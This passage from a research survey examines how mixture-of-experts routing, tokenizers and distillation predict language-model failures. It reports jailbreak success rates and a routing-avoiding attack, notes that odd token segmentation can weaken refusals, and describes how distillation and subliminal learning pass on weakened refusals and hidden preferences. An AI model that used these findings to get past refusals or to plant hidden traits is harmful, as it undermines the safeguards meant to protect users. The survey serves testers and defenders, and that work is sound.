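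To test their argument, Liang and colleagues trained the small expert model OLMoE in both ways and then forced each version to use the original model's routing while it read the prompt. The table gives the range, across three kinds of jailbreak, of the share of responses that a language model judged harmless:

| Version of OLMoE | With its own routing | With the original routing |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10–47% | (same) |
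| Ordinary safety training | 99–100% | 54–61% |
| RASA | 100% | 94–96% |

Ordinary training relied partly on rerouting, but between about a quarter and a half of its improvement survived with the original routing restored, so it had also repaired some experts. The test also favors RASA, because RASA's router had moved much less from the original and restoring the original routing changed less.

A test that changed the experts' weights avoids this problem. When Liang and colleagues returned the repaired experts (10–15% of those in each layer) to their original weights, the share of harmless responses fell from 100% to 31%. Doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen experts left it at 92%. They also designed an attack to avoid the repaired experts. It succeeded 85% of the time against the original model, 60% after ordinary training and 12% after RASA.

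RASA's protection depended heavily on which attacks the training included. After training on one kind of jailbreak, Qwen3-30B-A3B gave harmless responses to between 0% and 50% of the other two kinds. Training on all three raised the share to 100% for each, but the model then refused 24% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, up from 5%. Against attackers who adapt over a long conversation, an extended version of RASA reached only 45–55%. Liang and colleagues didn't train a dense model for comparison, so their results show how to make an expert model safer, but not whether it was less safe than a dense model to begin with.

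### Tokens sent to the wrong experts

Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, looked for bad routing in Qwen3-30B-A3B's correct solutions to hard maths problems. At each token, they replaced the eight experts chosen in the last layer with each of 32 other sets of eight in turn, all drawn from the router's 32 highest-scoring experts. They measured the probability of the actual next token under each set.

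For 79% of tokens, the router's choice of experts hardly mattered, because nearly every set gave the right token a probability close to 100%. The router chose poorly on the 6.9% of tokens where the alternative sets gave the right token a probability of 50% or less on average. Its choice was the best of the 33 sets for only 0.8% of these tokens, compared with the 3% expected from picking at random. The router's choice gave the right token a probability of 40.2% on average, while the best set gave it 60.6%. In three other expert models, the gap on such tokens was 12 to 25 points.

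Part of this gap comes from hindsight, since the best of 33 attempts will usually beat any one of them. The router's choice did about as well as the average alternative, which is a fairer comparison. So on difficult tokens, the router seems to add little once it has narrowed the options to plausible experts.

Better routing can recover some of the loss. Yoon and colleagues retrained only the last layer's router, less than 0.001% of the model's parameters, and two models became slightly better at competition maths. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) instead trains the experts to cope with plausible but imperfect routing. Neither result shows that a dense model would do better on the same tokens. It can't misroute them, but it may predict them just as poorly.

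### When other texts in the batch matter

Some implementations cap the number of tokens each expert can process, so that no expert holds up the rest. The code in *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) computes the cap as

cap = γ × (tokens in the batch × k) / number of experts

where γ sets how much slack to allow. With eight tokens, four experts, two choices per token and γ = 1, each expert can take four tokens. If six tokens choose expert A, two of them lose it. A token that loses all its chosen experts gets no update from any expert in that layer, which *Mixture of Tokens* (2023) calls token dropping.

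In *OpenMoE* (2024), later tokens are dropped when the expert they are assigned to is already full. For example, if one expert specialises in line breaks and a text starts with many of them, that expert can fill up before other tokens assigned to it arrive. The model dropped only a small proportion of tokens on ordinary pretraining text. In *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023), token dropping increased quickly with the number of experts.

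This weakness depends as much on the software as on the architecture, since routing without a cap drops no tokens. Dense models can also give different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that this happens even when the model always chooses the most probable token. According to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the main reason is that the batch size varies with server load. In an expert model, a tiny numerical difference could also change the result of a close contest such as the one between B and C, but nobody seems to have measured how often this changes an answer.

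### Memorisation and reasoning in matched models

In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) compared dense and expert models of many sizes trained on the same data. They trained one set of models on about 65 billion tokens of general text and another on about as much mathematics. Scores on world-knowledge questions followed the models' total number of parameters, whether or not those parameters were divided among experts. On common-sense and maths tests, expert models did worse than dense models with the same total number of parameters.

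Simpler tasks showed the same pattern. An expert model with 42 million active parameters memorised an invented phone book better than a dense model with ten times as many parameters. Adding experts barely helped models find the shortest path through a network of 50 points, but making the models wider did help.

The theory behind this concerns width, the number of values a layer uses to represent each token. A dense layer's parameter count grows roughly with the square of its width. If an expert model with K experts has the same total, its width must be smaller:

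width of the expert model = width of the dense model / √K

In a model with 64 experts, each token passes through a layer one eighth as wide as in an unsplit model with the same total number of parameters. Jelassi and colleagues proved that a one-layer model below a certain width can't always tell whether two points in a graph are joined by a two-step path, however many experts it has. Adding experts lets the model store more facts, but it doesn't make the layer that combines them any wider. The proof doesn't cover models with many layers or models that write out intermediate steps.

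The disadvantage in reasoning also depends on what the researchers hold equal. An expert model does much less computation per token than a dense model with the same total number of parameters. When Jelassi and colleagues instead compared models that predicted text equally well, the expert models were better on world knowledge and about equal on reasoning. Above a certain size, though, expert models lost more accuracy than dense ones when given new maths problems instead of ones from their training data. A test that reuses published problems could therefore overstate an expert model's ability more than a dense model's.

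In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) varied the number of experts from 8 to 256 and trained every model on 125 billion tokens. Adding experts always improved trivia scores. On school maths problems, it helped up to a point and then made the models worse, even as they got better at predicting their training text. Reinforcement learning raised the scores, but neither it nor taking the most common of 128 answers removed this pattern.

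They attribute this to a shortage of data. Reasoning was best at about 20 training tokens per parameter, or about 6 billion total parameters for 125 billion tokens. They expect that more data could shift the best design towards more experts. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) reports that expert models can beat dense ones with the same total number of parameters if training data is reused to meet the expert models' greater need for it.

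The line between memory and reasoning is also uncertain. Jelassi and colleagues class HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a description, as reasoning, while Nakamura and colleagues, who found that more experts improved scores on it, class it as memorisation. In a study of pragmatic reasoning, which means working out what a speaker intends, whether a model was dense or split into experts did not predict its score. A tester might reasonably expect an expert model to know more than a dense model that uses the same amount of computation, but has less reason to expect poor reasoning from an expert model trained on plenty of data.

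### No matched comparison for safety

No study appears to have trained a dense model and an expert model on the same data, given both the same refusal training, and compared how often they hallucinate, refuse or comply with jailbreaks. Better factual recall doesn't necessarily mean fewer hallucinations, because a model that recalls more facts may also guess more often. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) is about detecting false answers in expert models, and doesn't compare how often dense and expert models give them.

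The closest evidence on refusals comes from Yan and colleagues, who tested dense and expert models from the same families. These are the shares of plain harmful requests that got a harmful answer:

| Setting | Qwen3-4B (dense) | Qwen3-8B (dense) | Qwen3-32B (dense) | Qwen3-30B-A3B (experts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning off | 15.4% | 9.8% | 7.6% | 7.4% |
| Written reasoning on | 22.9% | 15.7% | 23.1% | 14.1% |

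On ordinary requests, the expert model did at least as well as every dense model, even though the jailbreaks of Lai and colleagues had removed more of its refusals than of Qwen3-32B's.

Yan and colleagues also fine-tuned four dense models and four expert models on maths and measured how much more often the models gave harmful answers afterwards. Training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, raised the rate by an average of 6.5 points in the dense models and 3.6 in the expert models, and the researchers concluded that expert models are less vulnerable to this kind of damage. But when the training solutions were edited to contain lazy reasoning, the average rise was larger in the expert models (16.8 points against 12.9), largely because of a 36-point rise in Mixtral.

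*Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models* studied three mixture-of-experts models fine-tuned on insecure code and unsafe medical advice. Such training can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. The models that used a smaller share of their experts for each token misbehaved less, but there were only three models, each from a different developer, so the difference could easily be due to something other than the routing.

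## Which failures come from the tokenizer?

Attention layers, recurrent states and experts all depend on the tokens the tokenizer produces. Builders often reuse an existing tokenizer, as Meta did when it took GPT-2's tokenizer for its OPT models. The tokenizer is the easiest part of a model to inspect, because anyone who has it can see, without running the model, how it splits a text. If the tokenizer causes particular failures, testers could predict them with very little effort.

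### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. The method starts with single characters or bytes, finds the most common pair of neighbouring units in a sample of text, and merges that pair into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, often between 30,000 and 260,000 tokens.

Suppose the sample contains "at" four times, "hat" six times and "that" five times. The pair a + t occurs 15 times, so the first merge creates "at". The pair h + at then occurs 11 times, so the second merge creates "hat", and the third, t + hat, creates "that". The tokenizer splits new text by applying these merges in the order it learned them, so "that" becomes a single token. The typo "thta" contains none of the merged pairs, so it stays as t/h/t/a and shares no token with "that", even though the letters are the same.

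The model looks up a learned vector for each token. If the tokenizer splits the misspelling "thta" into t, h, t and a, what the model has learned about the vector for "that" doesn't help it with the vectors for those letters. It has to learn the misspelling separately, from any examples in its training text.

Altıntaş and colleagues give a Turkish example in which a typist puts the space in "gün sayısı" ("number of days") one letter too late and gets "güns ayısı".

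| Tokenizer | Correct phrase | Misplaced space |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 | gün/sayısı | gü/ns/ay/ısı |
| mBERT | gün/sayısı | gün/s/ay/ısı |
| ByT5 | 13 bytes | the same 13 bytes, with two swapped |

In one example, a typo makes Llama's tokenizer split a phrase into four fragments instead of two whole words. None of the fragments is a token in the correct phrase, and one of them, "ay", happens to be the Turkish word for "month". ByT5 has no learned vocabulary and treats every byte as a token, so the same typo changes very little of its input.

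### Fourteen models with different tokenizers

To measure such effects, Altıntaş and colleagues trained their fourteen matched models with tokenizers from well-known systems, including GPT-2, GPT-4o, Llama-3.2 and Qwen-3. Each model has about 1 billion parameters, not counting the token vectors, and trained on about 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. The models started from the same initial weights, and any token that appeared in several vocabularies started with the same vector in each.

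The test, TokSuite, is built on 40 easy questions, such as how many days a week has. Native speakers translated them from English into the other four languages and wrote altered versions based on what people really type, such as Turkish from an English keyboard, Chinese in Latin letters, or Farsi with optional vowel marks. With smaller sets of maths and science questions, there are about 5,000 items, all multiple choice. The measure is

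relative drop = (accuracy on originals − accuracy on altered versions) / accuracy on originals

A model that gets 90% of the originals right and 67.5% of the altered versions has a relative drop of 0.225 / 0.90 = 0.25. These are the results for seven of the fourteen tokenizers:

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Accuracy on originals | Average drop | Drop for Unicode styling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
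| XGLM | 256,008 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ByT5 | 259 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.2 | 128,256 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Qwen-3 | 151,646 | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Tekken | 130,000 | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.54 |

Tokenizers have the clearest effect on decorative text. Unicode has separate characters for circled, script and double-struck versions of ordinary letters. People read a circled "Python" as "Python", but most tokenizers don't convert the circled letters to plain ones. The average drop for such styling was 0.53, the largest for any kind of change. XGLM's drop was only 0.11 because its tokenizer does convert them before splitting the text into tokens.

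The same rule predicts where XGLM does badly. Its tokenizer can't undo upside-down letters or added accents, and XGLM had the largest average drop of all the tokenizers on a set of changes that included these (0.53, against a mean of 0.45). The tokenizer also turns a superscript 2 into an ordinary 2, so the model can't tell m² from m2 or write m². A tester could predict all this from the tokenizer's settings alone. The prediction about styling also held outside the matched models. The original XGLM model with 564 million parameters, which other researchers had trained on other data, had the same drop of 0.11.

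TokenMonster had the smallest average drop, although its vocabulary is small and was built from English text only. But it also had the lowest accuracy on the original questions. Multiplying the averages suggests that it got about 63% of the altered questions right (0.76 × 0.83), compared with about 62% for Tekken and 65% for Qwen-3. These figures are rough because the two averages weight the question types differently, but the tokenizers with the smallest and largest drops seem to produce about the same number of correct answers on altered text.

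Another experiment shows that the drop can be misleading. Altıntaş and colleagues made the model with Gemma-2's tokenizer compute its probabilities byte by byte, without retraining it. Its average drop shrank from 0.26 to 0.17, but its accuracy on the original questions fell from 0.86 to 0.65, so it probably got fewer altered questions right than before.

### Do byte-level models avoid the problem?

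Typing errors, missing spaces and similar noise caused an average drop of 0.15 in English and 0.21 in the other languages. ByT5's drop on non-English noise was 0.18, among the three smallest, and its drop on English spelling and grammar errors was 0.04, the smallest of any tokenizer. This fits the Turkish example, since a typing error changes only a few bytes.

The disadvantage of reading bytes is that the same text takes many more tokens. ByT5 needs 4.4 tokens for an average English word and 7.7 for a Farsi one, while XGLM needs 1.2 and 1.4. Some newer models deal with this by learning to group bytes into longer units as they read.

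Two such designs, the Byte Latent Transformer and Bolmo, did not share ByT5's robustness. On English noise, Bolmo-1B had a drop of 0.23, larger than that of any of the fourteen matched models. The Byte Latent Transformer did well on English noise (0.06) but not on noise in other languages (0.23). Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that learned grouping is itself a kind of tokenization and can have the same weaknesses. These models differ from ByT5 in training and architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grouping. Still, a tester shouldn't assume a model is robust to typing errors just because it reads bytes.

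### How much of the difference comes from the tokenizer?

Control experiments by Altıntaş and colleagues give reasons to doubt their conclusion that tokenizer design matters more for robustness than model size or training length.

The researchers retrained the Llama-3.2 model from two other random starting points, and the three versions had average drops of 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27. Nine of the fourteen tokenizers have averages within that range, so they may differ only by chance. The models were also trained on different amounts of text, from 100 GB for ByT5 to 477 GB for XGLM, because a token covers more text in some vocabularies than in others. When the researchers retrained four of the models on identical text, the average drops ranged from 0.23 to 0.25, compared with 0.22 to 0.26 before. The averages are therefore of little use for comparing most pairs of tokenizers, though large differences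 on one kind of input, like XGLM's, are much more convincing.

The evidence on model size is mixed. With Llama-3.2's tokenizer, the average drop was 0.26 at both 300 million and 1 billion parameters, and 0.22 at 7 billion. The drop for Unicode styling stayed close to 0.6 at all three sizes. But from the smallest model to the largest, the drop for noise fell from 0.20 to 0.09 in English and from 0.26 to 0.14 in the other languages.

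Models released by companies and research groups, most of them trained for far longer, had an average drop of 0.16. Altıntaş and colleagues call this a modest improvement, but for some models it is large. Qwen3-8B-Base and the matched Qwen-3 model use the same tokenizer and were about equally accurate on the original questions (0.87 and 0.88), but their average drops were 0.11 and 0.26. This difference of 0.15 is larger than the gap between the best and worst tokenizers in the suite, and it must come from something other than the tokenizer, such as size, data or training.

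The test has other limits. All the altered versions in the five languages come from the same 40 questions, and one question out of 40 is worth 2.5 percentage points. Not every alteration tests tokenization. Changing "week" to "weak" made six of the fourteen models answer wrongly, although both words are single tokens. The matched models are base models without instruction tuning, and they choose between given answers, so the results don't show how often an assistant would misunderstand a badly typed request.

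It is also hard to tell which feature of a tokenizer matters, because the fourteen differ in vocabulary size, algorithm, training text and treatment of spaces and numbers all at once. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that TokenMonster does well because it splits a word the same way wherever it occurs, while many other tokenizers have separate tokens for "hello" with and without a space before it. Testing this would require tokenizers that differ only in this respect.

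### Glitch tokens

The tokenizer can help predict failures on individual tokens. Builders often choose a vocabulary using one collection of text and then train the model on another. If a string was common in the first but absent from the second, the model has a token whose meaning it never learned. Byte-pair encoding can also leave unused fragments in the vocabulary. Even if "hat" had only occurred inside "that", it would still have become a token as an intermediate step in building the longer word. In Qwen3.8-27B, "rastructure" is an intermediate step towards "Infrastructure", and the model handles the whole word well but fails tests on the fragment.

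Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, showed how to find undertrained tokens from a model's weights. The title refers to "SolidGoldMagikarp", a token notorious for causing strange behaviour. The search works because many training recipes shrink all the weights slightly at every step, and only tokens that occur in the text receive updates that counteract this. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay setting of 0.1, each step multiplies an unused token's vector by

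1 − 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.9999

After 10,000 training steps, an unused token's vector has about 37% of its original length, so an unusually short vector is a sign of an unused token. A tester can confirm this by asking the model to repeat the token's string. Land and Bartolo found that typically 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary was undertrained.

This prediction identifies the exact inputs on which a model will probably fail, and testers can sometimes make it even for closed models. According to its model card, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss uses a tokenizer that extends the one for GPT-4o and o4-mini. Testers can therefore look for suspicious tokens in gpt-oss and try them on the closed models. Many of the odd tokens in gpt-oss have unusually long vectors, so a search only for short ones would miss them.

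Recent models still have glitch tokens. In 2025, a user asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", and it replied with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of similar problems in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. The paper also tests every token in ten open models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4, by asking each model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters. Between 11.9% and 19.5% of the tokens failed at least one of these tests.

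Those figures don't mean the problem has grown since 2024, because Tang and colleagues count a token as a glitch if the model can repeat it but miscounts its characters, a much milder failure than Land and Bartolo were looking for. The rate also depends on more than the tokenizer. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B share a vocabulary, but 17.2% of the tokens failed in the smaller model and 12.4% in the larger one.

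Tang and colleagues provide good evidence that many of these failures are caused by how text is split into tokens. One model's vocabulary has "Fortawesome" as a single token, and when asked about it, the model described a game about building forts. When the user typed "fort awesome", the model correctly described a library of icons. The researchers therefore replaced glitch tokens with other tokens that spell the same string, without changing the text or the model. Undoing only the last merge fixed 38% to 44% of the glitch tokens in three models. Searching for the best replacement for each token fixed an average of 85% across all ten models.

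The repair also raised five models' average accuracy from 45.2% to 67.8% on more practical tasks involving glitch tokens, namely answering questions, copying and code completion. Ordinary users will rarely type glitch tokens, but a product name, database field or variable name can be one, so a company could check its own names against a model's vocabulary before using the model.

Unusual segmentation can also weaken a model's refusals, according to earlier work that Altıntaş and colleagues cite.

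### Digits in groups of three

Tokenizers also differ in how they cut numbers. Those of Qwen-3 and Gemma-2 make every digit a token, while those of GPT-4o and Llama-3.2 first cut numbers into groups of three, starting from the left. The second method makes addition awkward. Take 1234 + 56111:

| Grouping | First number | Second number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | 123/4 | 561/11 | 573/45 |
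| From the right | 1/234 | 56/111 | 57/345 |

To add 1,234 and 56,111 with digits grouped from the right, the model can add 234 to 111 and 1 to 56. With groups from the left, "123" stands for 1,230 and "561" stands for 56,100, so adding the tokens in matching positions gives nonsense. *IGC* (2025), which built a calculator into Llama 3.1 8B, points out that the model can't determine the place value of a digit in the first token until it has the length of the whole number.

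In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) tested how digit grouping affects arithmetic in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without changing either model. Writing numbers with commas, as in 56,111, makes the tokenizer group the digits from the right, which greatly improved the models' arithmetic. With the usual left-to-right grouping, the errors followed regular patterns, which suggests that the models were applying a systematic method rather than guessing. The models could also easily convert numbers between the two groupings, and letting them do so before calculating recovered the lost accuracy.

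It is unclear how much digit grouping still matters. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, calls number tokenization a persistent bottleneck, but the studies it cites for this date from 2023 and 2024. A model that writes out its steps can regroup the digits, and one with a calculator only needs to copy the numbers correctly. The prediction therefore applies best to models that answer immediately, without tools. A tester can easily check it by giving a model the same sums with and without commas.

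### Counting letters

A model that receives whole tokens isn't given their letters. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) gives the example of "unbelievable", which GPT-4o receives as un/bel/ievable. To count the letter "e", the model has to find the count for each token (zero, one and two) and add them up. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) tested GPT-4o on counting the letter "r" in 7,790 English words and reported a significant failure rate.

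By late 2025, the leading models could correctly answer how many times "r" occurs in "strawberry", the best-known example of this failure. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on that question. Small changes to it still caused errors in November 2025. Gemini miscounted when "strawberry" had an extra "r" and a distracting remark in brackets, and ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 failed on other variants. The researchers picked these examples from a few attempts, so the examples show that such errors were easy to find, but not how common they were.

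The tests by Tang and colleagues give a better estimate of how often models can spell their own tokens. Across the ten models, 80.5% to 88.1% of tokens passed all three tests, which included spelling and counting characters. GPT-4 did much better on McCoy and colleagues' spelling test, but that test used only whole words, while a full vocabulary also contains fragments, pieces of code and strings from many languages. Tang and colleagues turned off written reasoning in the Qwen models, though it probably helps, as it did when DeepSeek-R1 spelled out DEEPSEEK before counting its letters.

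A useful test of letter counting therefore uses made-up or misspelled words instead of famous examples. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) describes a way to check whether the tokenizer causes the failure. The tester gives the model the same string of letters twice, once as ordinary text, which the tokenizer merges into groups of two to four letters, and once with separators that make each letter its own token. If the model counts correctly only with the separators, it can count but can't identify the letters inside merged tokens. If it fails both times, the tokenizer isn't the main cause.

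## What does a distilled model inherit, and what does it lose?

Developers often train a small student model on a larger teacher's outputs, because the student is cheaper to run and the teacher can generate as much training data as they need. The student is usually already pretrained, and sometimes has had refusal training, so distillation can remove behaviour as well as add it.

### Learning from probabilities or from written answers

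The simplest way to distil a model is to train the student on text that the teacher has written. The penalty for each token is the usual −log q, where q is the probability the student gave that token. The alternative is to train the student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The penalty is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities q are from the teacher's probabilities p:

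penalty = Σ p(token) × log [p(token) / q(token)]

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives Canberra 0.7, Sydney 0.2 and Melbourne 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The penalty is

0.7 × log(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.4) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.1) = 0.236 − 0.139 + 0 = 0.097

The penalty reaches zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, including the 0.2 for Sydney. If the student is trained only on the teacher's answer, "Canberra", and gives it a probability of 0.5, the penalty is −log 0.5, or 0.69, and it reaches zero only when that probability rises to 1. The student could still learn that the teacher outputs Sydney a fifth of the time from thousands of sampled answers to the same question, but not from a single answer.

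This suggests three ways in which distillation could go wrong:

- Confidence without knowledge: a large teacher may know an obscure birthday and state it plainly. A student that never read the date can memorise that one answer, but on other birthdays it may learn only to state a date plainly.
- Inherited quirks: the penalty falls whenever the student becomes more like the teacher, including in ways the builder didn't intend.
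- Lost refusals: the penalty covers only the examples in the training data. If none of them calls for a refusal, nothing in the penalty preserves the student's refusals as its weights change.

### Safe answers that made students less safe

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried to use distillation to strengthen refusals. They gave OpenAI's o1-mini about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and trained three open models on its written answers. On a separate set of 3,150 prompts, o1-mini gave unsafe answers 3.1% of the time, less often than any of the students. Yet all three students gave unsafe answers more often after learning from it:

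| Student | Unsafe answers before | After training on all answers | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Llama's increase could be chance, but the other two held up when the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds.

The kind of answer o1-mini gave seems to be part of the cause. A language model classed 57.2% of its answers as simple refusals and 33.1% as "boundary" cases, such as careful discussions of controversial history or attempts to steer an unsafe role-play somewhere harmless. When Zhang and colleagues trained only on the simple refusals, Llama and Qwen ended up safer than they started, and Gemma's increase shrank from 16.6 percentage points to 7.0. The filtered dataset was also smaller, which may explain some of the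 improvement.

The student models still got worse at maths when the data was cleaned. Llama's score on school maths problems fell from 70.4% to 62.6% after training on all the answers, and to 61.5% after training on simple refusals.

The students' small size doesn't explain the result either, because unsafe answers also rose in larger models, by 8.4 points in a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, 6.8 in a 12-billion Gemma 3 and 0.9 in a 14-billion Qwen3. Most of these experiments used low-rank adapters (LoRA), which freeze the original weights and train a small addition to them, but training all of Gemma-2-2B's weights gave a similar result (19.8%).

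Zhang and colleagues suspect that the students also magnified o1-mini's weaknesses. Testing that would require training the same students on the same prompts, but with answers from another source, such as human writers. The study shows that training on o1-mini's answers weakened refusals, but not whether other answers would have done the same.

### Harmless data and the format of the prompt

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. They distilled three small models from larger ones in the same families, using harmless instructions with reference answers. Half of the training penalty came from the reference answers and half from the teacher's probabilities. As a control, they fine-tuned the same models on the same data without a teacher.

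They ran each version twice, once with the chat template and once without it. A chat template is a set of markers that show where the user's message and the assistant's reply begin. All the finished models received the template during testing. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests:

| Model and test | Original | Fine-tuned, no template | Distilled, no template | Fine-tuned, chat template | Distilled, chat template |
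|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.1% | 27.4% | 28.7% | 30.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 12.2% | 29.8% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 28.7% | 19.2% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 20.4% | 14.3% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 35.2% | 34.9% | 41.7% | 41.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 17.8% | 31.9% | 30.8% |

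Distillation with the chat template weakened refusals in every row, although the data contained nothing harmful. But fine-tuning without a teacher weakened them nearly as much in most rows, and slightly more in three of them. The teacher added a large effect only for Llama on HarmBench, about 17 points in either format. Most of the weakening here therefore comes from further training on chat-formatted data rather than from distillation itself.

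Budathoki and colleagues argue that the student's format is the main cause, but their own test suggests that the combination of formats is. Llama's rate on HarmBench was 13.4%, close to the original, when only the student used the template, and 11.4% when only the teacher did. The large increases came when both models used the same format.

The format also changed the students' activations. Researchers can estimate a direction in a model's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. After distillation without the template, this direction was almost the same as in the original model. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.97 to 0.99, where 1 means the directions are identical. With the template, it was 0.53 to 0.75.

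Leaving out the template is only a partial solution. Students distilled with the template followed ordinary instructions better, and students distilled without it were also less safe than the originals on SORRY-Bench when the test prompts lacked the template.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a student model can pick up a teacher's preference from data with no visible connection to it, which they called subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A teacher receives a hidden instruction such as "You love owls" and then continues lists of random numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains something other than numbers and fine-tune a student on the rest, without showing it the instruction. The student often names the owl when asked for its favourite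 animal.

Cloud and colleagues reported that a preference can pass through numbers only if the teacher and student start from the same model. A toy example shows why that might matter. Suppose a model's score for writing the number 7 is 2w and its score for "owl" is 3w, where w is a single weight. Both models start with w = 1. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its w to 1.2, which also raises its score for 7 from 2.0 to 2.4. A student that learns to match the teacher's score for 7 must also reach w = 1.2, so its score for "owl" rises from 3.0 to 3.6. In an unrelated model, the weight that determines the score for 7 may not affect the score for "owl".

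Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, measured how much a shared starting point matters. They mainly used Pythia models with 160 million parameters, and compared each student with controls that had learned from the numbers of an unbiased model:

| Relation between teacher and student | Runs in which the preference exceeded every control's | Median increase in those runs |
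|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial random weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect therefore doesn't require a shared starting model, but it is much stronger with one. When the teacher and student started from different models, the strongest results often came after such long training that the student also got worse at predicting ordinary text.

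When students learned from the teacher's probabilities, those made from the same model as their teacher had no consistent advantage. The teacher's preference is less hidden here, because the probabilities include the animals' names even when the text mentions no animals. With the names removed from the penalty, students picked up much less of the preference, and almost none when the teacher and student were Pythia models of different sizes.

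In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that subliminal learning depends on low-rank adapters and disappears when the whole model is trained. Feng and colleagues disputed this after tuning the learning rate separately for each adapter size. They trained students on 25,800 lists of numbers from a teacher told to love cats. A student with the smallest adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trained. With far more data, training all the weights also transferred the preference. Tang and colleagues also found transfer in Pythia models when all the weights were trained.

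Nief and colleagues also found that an inherited preference can depend on the system prompt. In one experiment, a Qwen student trained with its default system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same prompt, and in 12.9% when tested with none. The rate before training was 8.9%. A tester who changes the system prompt could easily miss such a preference.

Students can inherit weakened refusals in the same way. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) weakened the refusals of two teachers by varying amounts, had them answer only harmless questions, and trained students from the same model families on the answers. Except in the mildest setting, where the teacher had barely changed, Qwen2.5 students acquired between about a third and 61% of the teacher's loss of safety. Llama 2 students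 acquired 25% to 32% when the teacher was badly compromised and almost none otherwise. The test used only 100 harmful prompts, so the exact shares are uncertain.

### Why lineage predicts more than the word "distilled"

A student's lineage is the model it started from and the model that taught it. A student can be distilled from a modified copy of its own starting model or from an unrelated model's written answers, but subliminal learning is a serious concern mainly in the first case. If a teacher has a known defect, testers should look for it first in students that share the teacher's starting model, even if their training data looks clean. If a student was trained on the teacher's probabilities, testers should look for the defect whatever model the student started from.

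The effect of distillation depends on the starting model, even when the teacher stays the same. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, training on the same o1-mini answers raised the rate of unsafe answers by 16.6 percentage points in Gemma-2-2B and by 2.6 in Qwen3-8B. The student's lineage also shows whether it had any refusal behavior that distillation could weaken.

### Distilled reasoning models

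The best-known distilled models are the R1-Distill series, Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on reasoning generated by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared several of them with the models they were fine-tuned from on two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA. DeepSeek-R1 itself answered 28.5% of SimpleQA and 79.0% of TriviaQA correctly.

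| Starting model | SimpleQA, before | SimpleQA, distilled | TriviaQA, before | TriviaQA, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1% | 5.2% | 64.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7% | 7.4% | 64.1% | 63.0% |
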